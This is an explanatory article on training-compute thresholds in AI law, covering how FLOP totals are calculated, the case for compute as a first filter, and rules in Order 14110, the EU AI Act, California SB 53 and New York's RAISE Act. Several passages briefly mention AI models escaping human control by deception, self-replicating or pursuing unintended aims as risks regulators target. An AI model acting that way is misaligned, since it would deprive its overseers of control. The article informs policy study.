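# Training-Compute Thresholds as Triggers for AI Regulation

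## What a training-compute threshold is

A training-compute threshold is a fixed amount of computation used to train an AI model, above which a law treats the model or its developer differently. Developers train a model by running a very long calculation on specialised chips, and the number of operations in that calculation is the model's training compute. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Under the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a general-purpose model, meaning one able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, counts as having "high impact capabilities" if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, unless its developer shows otherwise.

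Those numbers have 27 and 26 digits when written out. The totals come from short multiplications, not from counting each operation, and anyone who knows a few facts about a model can repeat them.

### How training becomes a count of operations

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed pattern, called its architecture. Training starts with nearly random parameters and a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the software runs a stretch of text through the model, multiplying the numbers that represent the tokens by the parameters and adding up the results, to predict the next token. It then compares the prediction with the actual next token and, in the backward pass, works back through the model to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error. The software adjusts each parameter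 slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, then repeats the process with more text.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. Pre-training teaches the model to predict the next token, at massive scale. Post-training tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding. For a long time, pre-training took nearly all the compute. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, say fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Those figures are probably out of date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that improvements come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, although more compute in initial training still helps. People disagree about how much of this later work belongs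 in the legal total.

Almost all of the arithmetic consists of additions and multiplications on numbers with a decimal point. Each one is a floating-point operation, and a quantity of them is usually abbreviated as FLOP. The American order counted "integer or floating-point operations" so that a change in chip design would not make the rule ineffective, while the European text mentions only floating-point operations. The difference matters little today because most training uses floating-point arithmetic.

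FLOP measures an amount of work, like kilometres driven. It is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, which measures speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. A thousand such chips running at top speed would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, and ten thousand would reach 10^26 in the same time.

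Order 14110 set reporting thresholds of 10^26 operations for training a model and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster, a group of machines in one data centre joined by a fast network. The cluster threshold equals roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) report in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that xAI's cluster in Memphis reached that size in July 2024. A cluster threshold applies to whoever possesses the machines, even if they only run finished models for customers, while a training threshold applies to a model, whatever machines produced it. A cluster exactly at the American threshold would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% of full speed, which is closer to real practice. A developer with half as many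 machines would stay below the cluster threshold but could still cross the training threshold by running them for twice as long.

### Two ways to calculate the total

One method starts from the model and its data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token, added across the two passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition for every token, or roughly two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because the software has to work out corrections for the intermediate results as well as for the parameters.

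The formula omits the computation language models use to compare the tokens in a text with one another, which grows with the length of the text. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the formula should count only those. A model with 400 billion parameters that uses 40 billion at a time needs about a tenth of the computation its total size suggests.

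The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their theoretical peak speed that the chips achieve. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the typical range for language models, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for an earlier step to finish. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which set out how the Commission interprets the AI Act, work through an example of an image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, or 7.2 × 10^8 seconds of chip time. With a rounded peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total is about 10^23 FLOP. At 25% utilisation, it would be half as large.

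A developer can use the parameter formula before training starts, but outsiders often can't use it because companies often keep the sizes of their models and datasets secret. The hardware formula needs information that is less sensitive, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check some of it. It also counts all the computation that took place, including computation from unusual training methods that the factor of six does not fit. It works less well when a law excludes some kinds of computation, because a chip's usage figures do not show what each operation was for. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simpler and better protects confidential information. The European Commission accepts any method if the developer documents its assumptions and judges the estimate accurate to within 30%.

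The two methods usually agree. Erben and colleagues report that the results differed by at most a factor of two, even where researchers had to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size doesn't matter for most models, but it could determine whether a model close to the threshold falls above or below it.

### Llama 3.1 405B and the two lines

Meta published both of the numbers that the parameter formula needs for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model it released in July 2024. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

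6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta's Llama Team reports the same figure. Erben and colleagues added the operations that the short formula omits and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 operations can be roughly checked against the hardware. Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips, and in the main configuration each ran at about 400 trillion FLOP/s, or about 41% of its peak. Together they would complete about 6.6 × 10^18 operations per second and take 67 days to reach the total. This is plausible, since Erben and colleagues put most training runs for leading models at two to four months.

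Llama 3.1 405B is therefore well above the European threshold, at nearly four times 10^25, and well below the American one, at 38% of 10^26. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, so the American threshold is ten times the European one, and models that fall between them can differ greatly in cost. Heim and Koessler found that the training compute of notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes around 20 months.

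Developers divide a compute budget between parameters and training data using scaling laws, which are experimentally established relationships between more training compute and lower prediction error. Meta's team trained a series of small models with budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP, found the best model size at each budget, and fitted a curve to the results. The best number of training tokens grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.53. The team extended the curve to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which gave a best size of 402 billion parameters, and then built a model with 405 billion. By the same exponent, a developer with ten times the compute would use about three times as many parameters and about 3.4 times as many tokens.

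Comparing two smaller models shows why lawmakers count operations rather than parameters, which would be simpler to count. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists both counts for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and *UberWeb* (2026) estimates them for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
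|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 17% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 380% | 38% |

Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, yet its training took more than five times as many operations, because Alibaba used 120 times as much text. A threshold based on parameters could therefore cover GPT-3 and miss Qwen3-8B, even though Qwen3-8B took more compute to train. The Commission says it chose compute partly because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number, so one threshold can replace two. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, which summarizes the report.

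The same amount of training compute can produce models of different quality. As researchers find better methods, developers need less compute to reach a given level of performance. This improvement in algorithmic efficiency means that a run of 10^25 FLOP yields a more capable model now than it did when legislators chose the number.

Llama 3.1 405B is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters. Others can then train it further on their own machines or remove its safeguards, and the original developer's training-compute figure will not include the compute they add.

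### Metric, level and legal effect

A threshold rule has three parts, which are a metric (the quantity to measure), a level (the number on that scale), and a legal effect (what follows when a model passes the level). People who argue about "the 10^25 threshold" often mean only one of these.

The legal effect of passing a threshold varies most from rule to rule. Under Order 14110, a company that passed 10^26 operations had to report information to the government. Under the AI Act, passing the threshold creates a presumption that holds unless the developer produces convincing evidence against it. In California, it gives the model a legal status, "frontier model." Policy writers generally use that term for a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, so its meaning changes as the field advances. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025)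 explains that the state's SB 53 instead defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Other provisions attach duties to the term. California therefore still uses the number that Order 14110 introduced, although President Trump rescinded that order through another order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.

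| Rule | Metric | Level | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, models (rescinded) | Integer or floating-point operations in training | 10^26 | Report to the government |
| Order 14110, clusters (rescinded) | Theoretical maximum operations per second | 10^20 per second | Report to the government |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Cumulative floating-point operations in training | 10^25 | Presumption of high-impact capabilities |
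| California SB 53 | Integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning | 10^26 | Status of "frontier model" |

An objection to one part of a threshold may not apply to the others. If 10^25 catches too many models, the level is too low, and raising it would fix the problem. If two models trained with equal compute differ widely in what they can do, the problem is the metric, and changing the number will not help much. A complaint that the duties cost too much is about the legal effect, and a legislature could lighten the duties without changing the number.

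The parts still depend on one another, because a rough metric does less harm when the consequence is mild. This is the reasoning behind Heim and Koessler's proposal to use compute as a cheap initial filter that selects models for closer examination. Safeguards are then chosen based on what that examination finds. If the filter selects a harmless model by mistake, its developer has to do some paperwork and testing, whereas a ban on every model above the threshold would keep that model off the market.

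## Where the idea came from and the argument for it

AI researchers were counting the operations used in training before anyone proposed regulating AI by that count. In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez wrote for OpenAI that new algorithms and data are hard to track, but compute is easy to quantify and so offers a way to measure one ingredient of AI progress. In 2020, Miles Brundage and colleagues, who were interested in how to check AI companies' claims about their own work, wrote that the lack of an agreed standard for measuring compute made companies' voluntary reports less useful and harder for outsiders to verify. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a 2025 law article by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, quotes both passages, neither of which ties a legal duty to the amount of compute.

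Several proposals for a legal threshold appeared in 2023, some of the earliest from companies. On 22 May, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people. Three days later, Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best available option for deciding which models to regulate. It envisaged a licensing system in which developers would give advance notice of large training runs. In July, Gillian Hadfield and colleagues called for national registries of large models, with a threshold that would combine capability with size, measured in parameters or compute. In September, Sarah Bauerle Danzman and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^25 operations for planned US rules on investment in "countries of concern". They wanted to adjust the figure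 for better algorithms, as economists adjust prices for inflation.

### Two proposals in detail

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made a much fuller case. The paper lists 24 authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and possibly licences for "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. It warned that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model, and that models can spread quickly. Some duties therefore had to begin before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous, which was too early to use a definition based on what the finished model can do. Developers had to be able to tell from their plans whether the rules would apply.

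A compute threshold was the simplest definition they could find that met this requirement. They gave 10^26 FLOP as an example and suggested exempting every model below it, so that small and academic developers could be sure whether the rules applied to them. But they were not fully satisfied with any definition they considered, and some of them preferred a relative threshold, which might cover any model that used more training compute than the systems already in use. The 10^26 example appears in the version of 7 November 2023, eight days after Order 14110 adopted the same number, so it is not evidence that the White House took its figure from the paper.

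In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) wanted a threshold for when a cloud company should investigate a customer. Since October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim opposed a ban on renting. They argued that the seller of a chip cannot take it back, whereas a cloud company can see how much computing a customer uses and cut the customer off at any time.

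Egan and Heim borrowed their scheme from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to establish who their customers are. A cloud company would watch for customers approaching the threshold, find out who owned and controlled them, keep records, and tell the government about any that matched a high-risk profile. The threshold would start at about the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which cost $50 million to train by the estimate they cite. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The cloud company would not need to see anyone's code or data, because it already records chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim admit that a company cannot tell from chip-hours alone whether a customer is training a model or just running one, and suggest that the way the customer has networked the chips may help distinguish the two.

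A small group of people developed these ideas. Heim also co-wrote both the 2024 paper with Koessler, which gives the most systematic defence of compute thresholds, and the law article by Pistillo and colleagues, so agreement among the three works is weaker support than it looks. Heim and Koessler remark that only a few papers had discussed such thresholds. Sara Hooker, who contributed to *Frontier AI Regulation*, published a critique in 2024 questioning whether compute is a good proxy for risk.

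### Four premises and a conclusion

The case these authors make comes down to this:

1. More training compute generally makes a general-purpose model more capable.
2. A more capable model has more potential to cause large-scale harm.
3. Developers can calculate training compute before they train, outsiders can check it, and a developer cannot cut it without losing capability.
4. Training compute tracks cost, so duties tied to it fall on developers rich enough to bear them.

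Conclusion: training compute is the best available first test for selecting models that deserve closer examination.

Heim and Koessler reach the conclusion from six features of training compute, which fit the premises as follows.

| Feature | What they mean by it | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-tracking | Compute rises with capability and, through capability, with risk | 1 and 2 |
| Easily measurable | It is a single number that costs little to calculate | 3 |
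| Difficult to circumvent | Using less of it makes the model weaker | 3 |
| Measurable before development and deployment | Developers know the figure in time to take precautions | 3 |
| Externally verifiable | Cloud companies can confirm it without learning trade secrets | 3 |
| Cost-tracking | Larger training runs cost proportionately more | 4 |

Four of the six features belong to premise 3, and only one concerns danger. Much of the appeal of compute is that a regulator can use it.

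The lower prediction error that scaling laws describe has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks. Anderljung and colleagues expected this pattern to explain a significant part of AI progress in the years after 2023. They also made the weaker claim that, whatever new methods researchers find, the most capable models will probably still be those that make good use of a great deal of compute. This could hold even if progress slowed. A compute threshold used as a first test relies only on the weaker claim. It does not have to predict what any one model can do, as long as the most capable models are mostly among those trained with the most compute.

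A model's particular abilities are harder to forecast than its prediction error, and some seem to appear suddenly. Anderljung and colleagues argue that if nobody can say in advance what the next, larger model will be able to do, regulators should be prudent and assume that it could be dangerous. They treat a very large training run as an early sign that such a model is coming.

More capable models have more potential to cause harm. Many abilities serve both good and bad purposes, so a model that finds security holes for a company's defenders can find them for a thief. A more capable model can also do more damage if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. People use capable models more widely and rely on them for more important work, so a fault such as biased output affects more people. Heim and Koessler concede that more capable models are also more accurate and harder to trick, and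 that there are no data on which tendency is stronger.

Anderljung and colleagues worried most about a model that helps a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, carries out catastrophic cyberattacks or evades human control. When they wrote, they did not think any general-purpose model was yet capable of such harm. Their argument rested on a forecast about later models, and they wanted rules in place before those models arrived.

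A leading training run often takes tens of thousands of chips and costs millions of dollars, so a developer has good reason to estimate the total compute before starting. Regulators can use that estimate to require precautions during training. The most obvious is protection against theft, because a thief could copy the model before its developer has tested it.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that a threshold has no effect if the regulator cannot find out who has crossed it, so outside checks matter. A few large cloud companies supply much of the world's rented computing, which makes these checks easier. Some researchers have also proposed chips that would verifiably record their own use. Checking what a model can do is more intrusive because the regulator may need access to the model, and it may also need the expertise to test it.

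A further argument is that a developer who stays below the threshold by using less compute still serves part of the rule's purpose. With the same architecture and training method, less compute produces a weaker model and therefore, if the first two premises hold, a less dangerous one. If the threshold were a test score, a developer might evade it by building a model that does badly on the test but is just as able in practice. Pistillo and colleagues add that compute is essential, since a developer can use less of it but cannot train a model without it.

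Gains in algorithmic efficiency complicate this argument. Heim and Koessler regard them as gradual progress across the whole field rather than a way for one company to evade the threshold, and they want regulators to revise the threshold in response. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a formula could lower it as new models do better on standard tests. The argument is therefore strongest against a developer who wants to evade the rule now, using current methods. Over several years, it depends on someone keeping the threshold up to date.

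**The burden falls mainly on well-funded developers.** Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assume that a developer can rent an H100 chip for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic, and they leave out staff and earlier experiments. Their estimate also implies that the chips run at a high share of their top speed. Meta achieved 400 trillion FLOP/s per chip with Llama 3.1 405B, and at that speed and the same rent, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million. Anderljung and colleagues put the cost near or above $100 million. Whichever figure is right, a university laboratory or a young company is unlikely to cross the American threshold by accident, and a company that can pay for such a run can also pay for some testing and paperwork.

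This premise weakens over time unless the threshold is raised. According to Heim and Koessler, the amount of computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold gradually comes within reach of smaller developers. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that their approach partly relies on capable models staying expensive. They would put more effort into regulating how people use the models and defending against dangerous uses if millions of people could build one.

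### Why not use another measure?

The premises alone do not establish the conclusion, because compute could have all of these advantages and another measure could still be a better first test. Heim and Koessler therefore rated the main candidates on the same features. These are their ratings for five measures that they judged a regulator could have before training begins.

| Measure | Follows risk | Easy to measure | Hard to circumvent | Checkable from outside | Follows cost |
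|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and training method | Low | Low | Low to medium | Medium | Low to medium |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Amount and quality of data | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | High | High |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium to high |

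The ratings are the authors' first-pass judgements, and another pair of experts might rate several items a step higher or lower. Compute is rated only "medium" for how well it tracks risk, no better than data and worse than a direct estimate of risk. It comes out ahead overall because it is rated high on every other criterion.

Parameters are as easy to count as operations, but the parameter count is easier to manipulate. A mixture-of-experts design can raise the count without making the model more capable. A developer can also lower it by "pruning" a finished model, which removes parameters that contribute little and leaves the model almost as capable. The count also doesn't reflect the amount of training, as the comparison of GPT-3 with Qwen3-8B showed.

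Anyone with access to a dataset can count its tokens, but there is no standard measure of their quality, and a small amount of very good text can be as useful for training as a much larger amount of poor text. A token count also leaves out how many times the model trained on the dataset. Training compute reflects both the dataset's size and the number of passes, though not its quality. If developers divide their compute budgets between parameters and data as scaling laws recommend, the compute figure gives a fair idea of each.

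A risk estimate directly addresses what the regulator cares about, which is how likely a model is to cause harm and how much. Heim and Koessler consider it the ideal basis for deciding on safeguards, once the methods mature. But it is too demanding for a first test. General-purpose AI has little history from which to calculate probabilities, the possible ways of causing harm are too many to list, and the estimate has to rely on expert judgement. It also takes a lot of work for each model. A regulator needs a first test to decide which developers should do that work, so requiring it of everyone would defeat the purpose.

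Anderljung and colleagues also considered regulating only those models likely to surpass the most capable models already shown to be safe. Such a rule would stay up to date as evidence came in, but it is difficult to predict which models will surpass the safe ones. A better algorithm could make a new model more dangerous than a safe predecessor, even if the new model used less compute and less data. The regulator would need to know which technical differences matter, and companies guard that information.

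Pistillo and colleagues argue that a compute threshold could be useful even where no law sets one. In October 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems", and a threshold could determine which organisations those are. In a lawsuit over harm caused by a model, training compute might also help a court decide whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. A developer who knowingly trained a model on an enormous scale would find it harder to claim surprise at what it could do. The court would weigh that alongside other evidence, such as the model's known capabilities, its safeguards and the setting in which people used it.

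## The 10^26 line in United States law

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made 10^26 operations a legal threshold in the United States. The order lasted less than fifteen months, but California and New York have put the same number in their statutes, and members of Congress have put it in bills. Over the same period, lawmakers have changed what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold, and most of them have added a financial test to determine which developers have the heavier duties.

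### Reporting under Order 14110

Biden aimed the order's reporting rules at "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined without mentioning compute. The definition covered broadly useful models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The text in the Federal Register gives examples: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control by deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to block those uses.

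A definition like that is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, so Biden instructed the Secretary of Commerce to write technical conditions for the models and clusters that companies had to report, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the duties would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that later laws copied.

Companies that were developing such a model, or showed that they intended to, had to tell the government about their current and planned training and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers. They had to report who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous, and describe what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology,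 a Commerce Department agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until the guidance came out, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication, but a company that had run no such tests had no results to report. Companies did not need the government's permission to train or release a model.

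For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences, the line was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower. GPT-3 took about three times that much computing, but its developer would not have had to report it, because it learned from ordinary text. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a run of 10^23 operations costs about $70,000, which many university laboratories could afford. The lower line therefore cannot be justified by the usual premise that only rich developers will cross a compute threshold. It needs a different justification, which is that these models deal directly with the material of biological weapons, so a small one might deserve attention that a small chatbot does not.

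Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster that met the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second had to report its existence, location and computing power.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer training a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Foreign companies that resold American cloud services would have to pass on the same information. This closely resembled a scheme that Egan and Heim had proposed. Harned points out in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that the rule combined the two thresholds, covering only models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a single cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A customer who divided the same run between several data centres would have fallen outside the temporary definition.

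### The legal basis and the end of the order

Congress had not passed a law on advanced AI models, so Biden relied on older statutes. For the reporting duties he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. For the cloud rules he used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. That act requires a declared national emergency, and Biden relied on one that President Obama had declared in 2015 over malicious cyber activity. Using existing statutes allowed the administration to act quickly, but the next president could end both sets of requirements by signing an order.

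The Commerce Department tried to turn the order into permanent regulations, starting with the cloud rule it proposed in January 2024. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule for American companies, titled *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models and Computing Clusters*. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a cluster above the limit within the next six months. The bureau kept the order's figure of 10^20 operations per second for clusters but raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The department had finalised neither proposal when Biden left office.

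President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This withdrew the instruction to collect reports, the temporary thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23, and the mandate for both proposed rules. The two statutes remain in force, so a later president could try to use them in the same way.

### An export licence that never took effect

In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration introduced a much stricter rule that used the 10^26 threshold. The Commerce Department's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* mainly limited exports of advanced chips, but it also required a licence to export the weights of some models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

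The licence requirement applied only to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. An export control on an open-weight model would achieve little, since anyone abroad can already download it. The department also exempted closed models that were less powerful than the best open-weight model. The threshold would therefore have risen automatically whenever someone published a strong enough open model. American regulators have rarely combined a fixed compute threshold with a relative one in this way.

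Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the framework. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it, so nobody ever had to comply with the licence requirement.

### California adds cost, then revenue

While the federal government was writing its rules, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices for cloud computing. Harned's note, written while the bill was pending, describes the compute and cost conditions as alternatives, but the bill that reached the governor required both. It also covered modified versions of such models if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

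Whether the compute or the cost condition would have mattered more depends on how efficiently a developer trains. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used roughly 1.4 × 10^26 before reaching $100 million, and the cost condition would have decided borderline cases. With chips running at the speed Meta achieved for Llama 3.1 405B, 10^26 operations would cost about $125 million, and the compute condition would have decided them. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have decided more cases, raising the effective compute threshold without a vote.

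SB 1047 would have required much more of developers than reporting. Before training a model, they would have had to write a safety and security protocol and make sure they could shut the model down completely. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Outside auditors would have checked their compliance every year, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, partly because it selected models by size and cost rather than by how people use them.

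Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly one year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The act defines a "foundation model" as one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A "frontier model" is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, whether integer or floating-point. The count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "frontier developer" is anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training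 of, a frontier model". Starting a run with the intention of passing 10^26 is enough, so a developer can come under the act before the model exists.

A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the preceding calendar year. Because affiliates count, a small laboratory that belongs to a large company is a large developer. The test no longer includes cost, or the lower compute threshold for biology, since a model that works only with DNA or protein sequences is hardly designed for general output.

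| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified model | Publish its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Safety plan | None | Write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework"; review it yearly; explain material changes within 30 days |
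| Models in use inside the company | None | Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the same office within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | None |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading claim about catastrophic risk | Make no such claim about compliance with the framework |
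| Employees | Do not punish or silence safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Give them an anonymous internal channel and monthly updates on what they report |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The act defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model providing expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

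As the last row of the table shows, the attorney general can seek the act's civil penalty only against frontier developers above the revenue line. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must publish a transparency report and disclose incidents, but it does not face that penalty if it does neither. Its employees can still sue if it retaliates against them, but otherwise compliance depends largely on the developer's willingness.

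In its framework, a large developer must define the capability levels that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess its models against them, and describe the safeguards it will apply. Compute therefore does not settle how the developer must treat a particular model. This is close to Heim and Koessler's idea of compute as an initial filter, but California leaves the second stage, the assessment of capabilities, to the developer. The company chooses its own capability levels, and the state can penalise it for breaking its framework but cannot reject the framework as too weak.

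The legislature also expected its definitions to become outdated. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the compute and revenue thresholds. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Heim and Koessler claimed much the same practical advantages for compute. The department can only make recommendations, and changing the thresholds requires a vote of the legislature. In its findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may eventually pose catastrophic risks too, which may require another law.

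### Other states follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Its original design was closer to SB 1047, and a model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs to be covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it into line with California's law, so a frontier model is now one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the main duties fall on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

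New York's act differs from California's mostly in enforcement, so a company that operates in both states can use one compute estimate and one revenue figure to determine whether each law covers it. Developers in New York must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services registers and oversees large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

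The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill groups Illinois's SB 315 with SB 53 and RAISE as "closely related State frontier-safety statutes".

In Utah, state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 with California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. His bill also required a child protection plan for chatbots with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved the bill without dissent, but on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

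The states' agreement on 10^26 is weak evidence that the number is right, because they drew on one another's texts and the number began as a temporary figure in a federal order. A shared definition is still useful, since a developer needs to do the calculation only once. It also makes the number harder to change, because a state that changes its threshold loses that benefit.

### Federal proposals since 2025

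The Trump administration and Congress have taken different approaches. The administration at first opposed most AI regulation, including state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) calls a notable departure for an administration that had favoured deregulation. The law firm describes the order as an attempt to show the government early what frontier models can do, before hackers have tools that find security flaws as well as defenders' current tools do.

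Order 14409 creates a category of "covered frontier models". According to the Congressional Research Service, the order expands voluntary oversight but does not require licensing or approval before release. It is uncertain whether training compute plays any part in defining the category, whose stated purpose concerns capabilities, particularly in cybersecurity. Because participation is voluntary, the category's boundary matters less to developers than the threshold in Order 14110, which required a report from any developer that crossed it.

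In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that keeps the threshold of more than 10^26 operations in its definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system". Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but that it would take effect only if both houses of Congress approved it.

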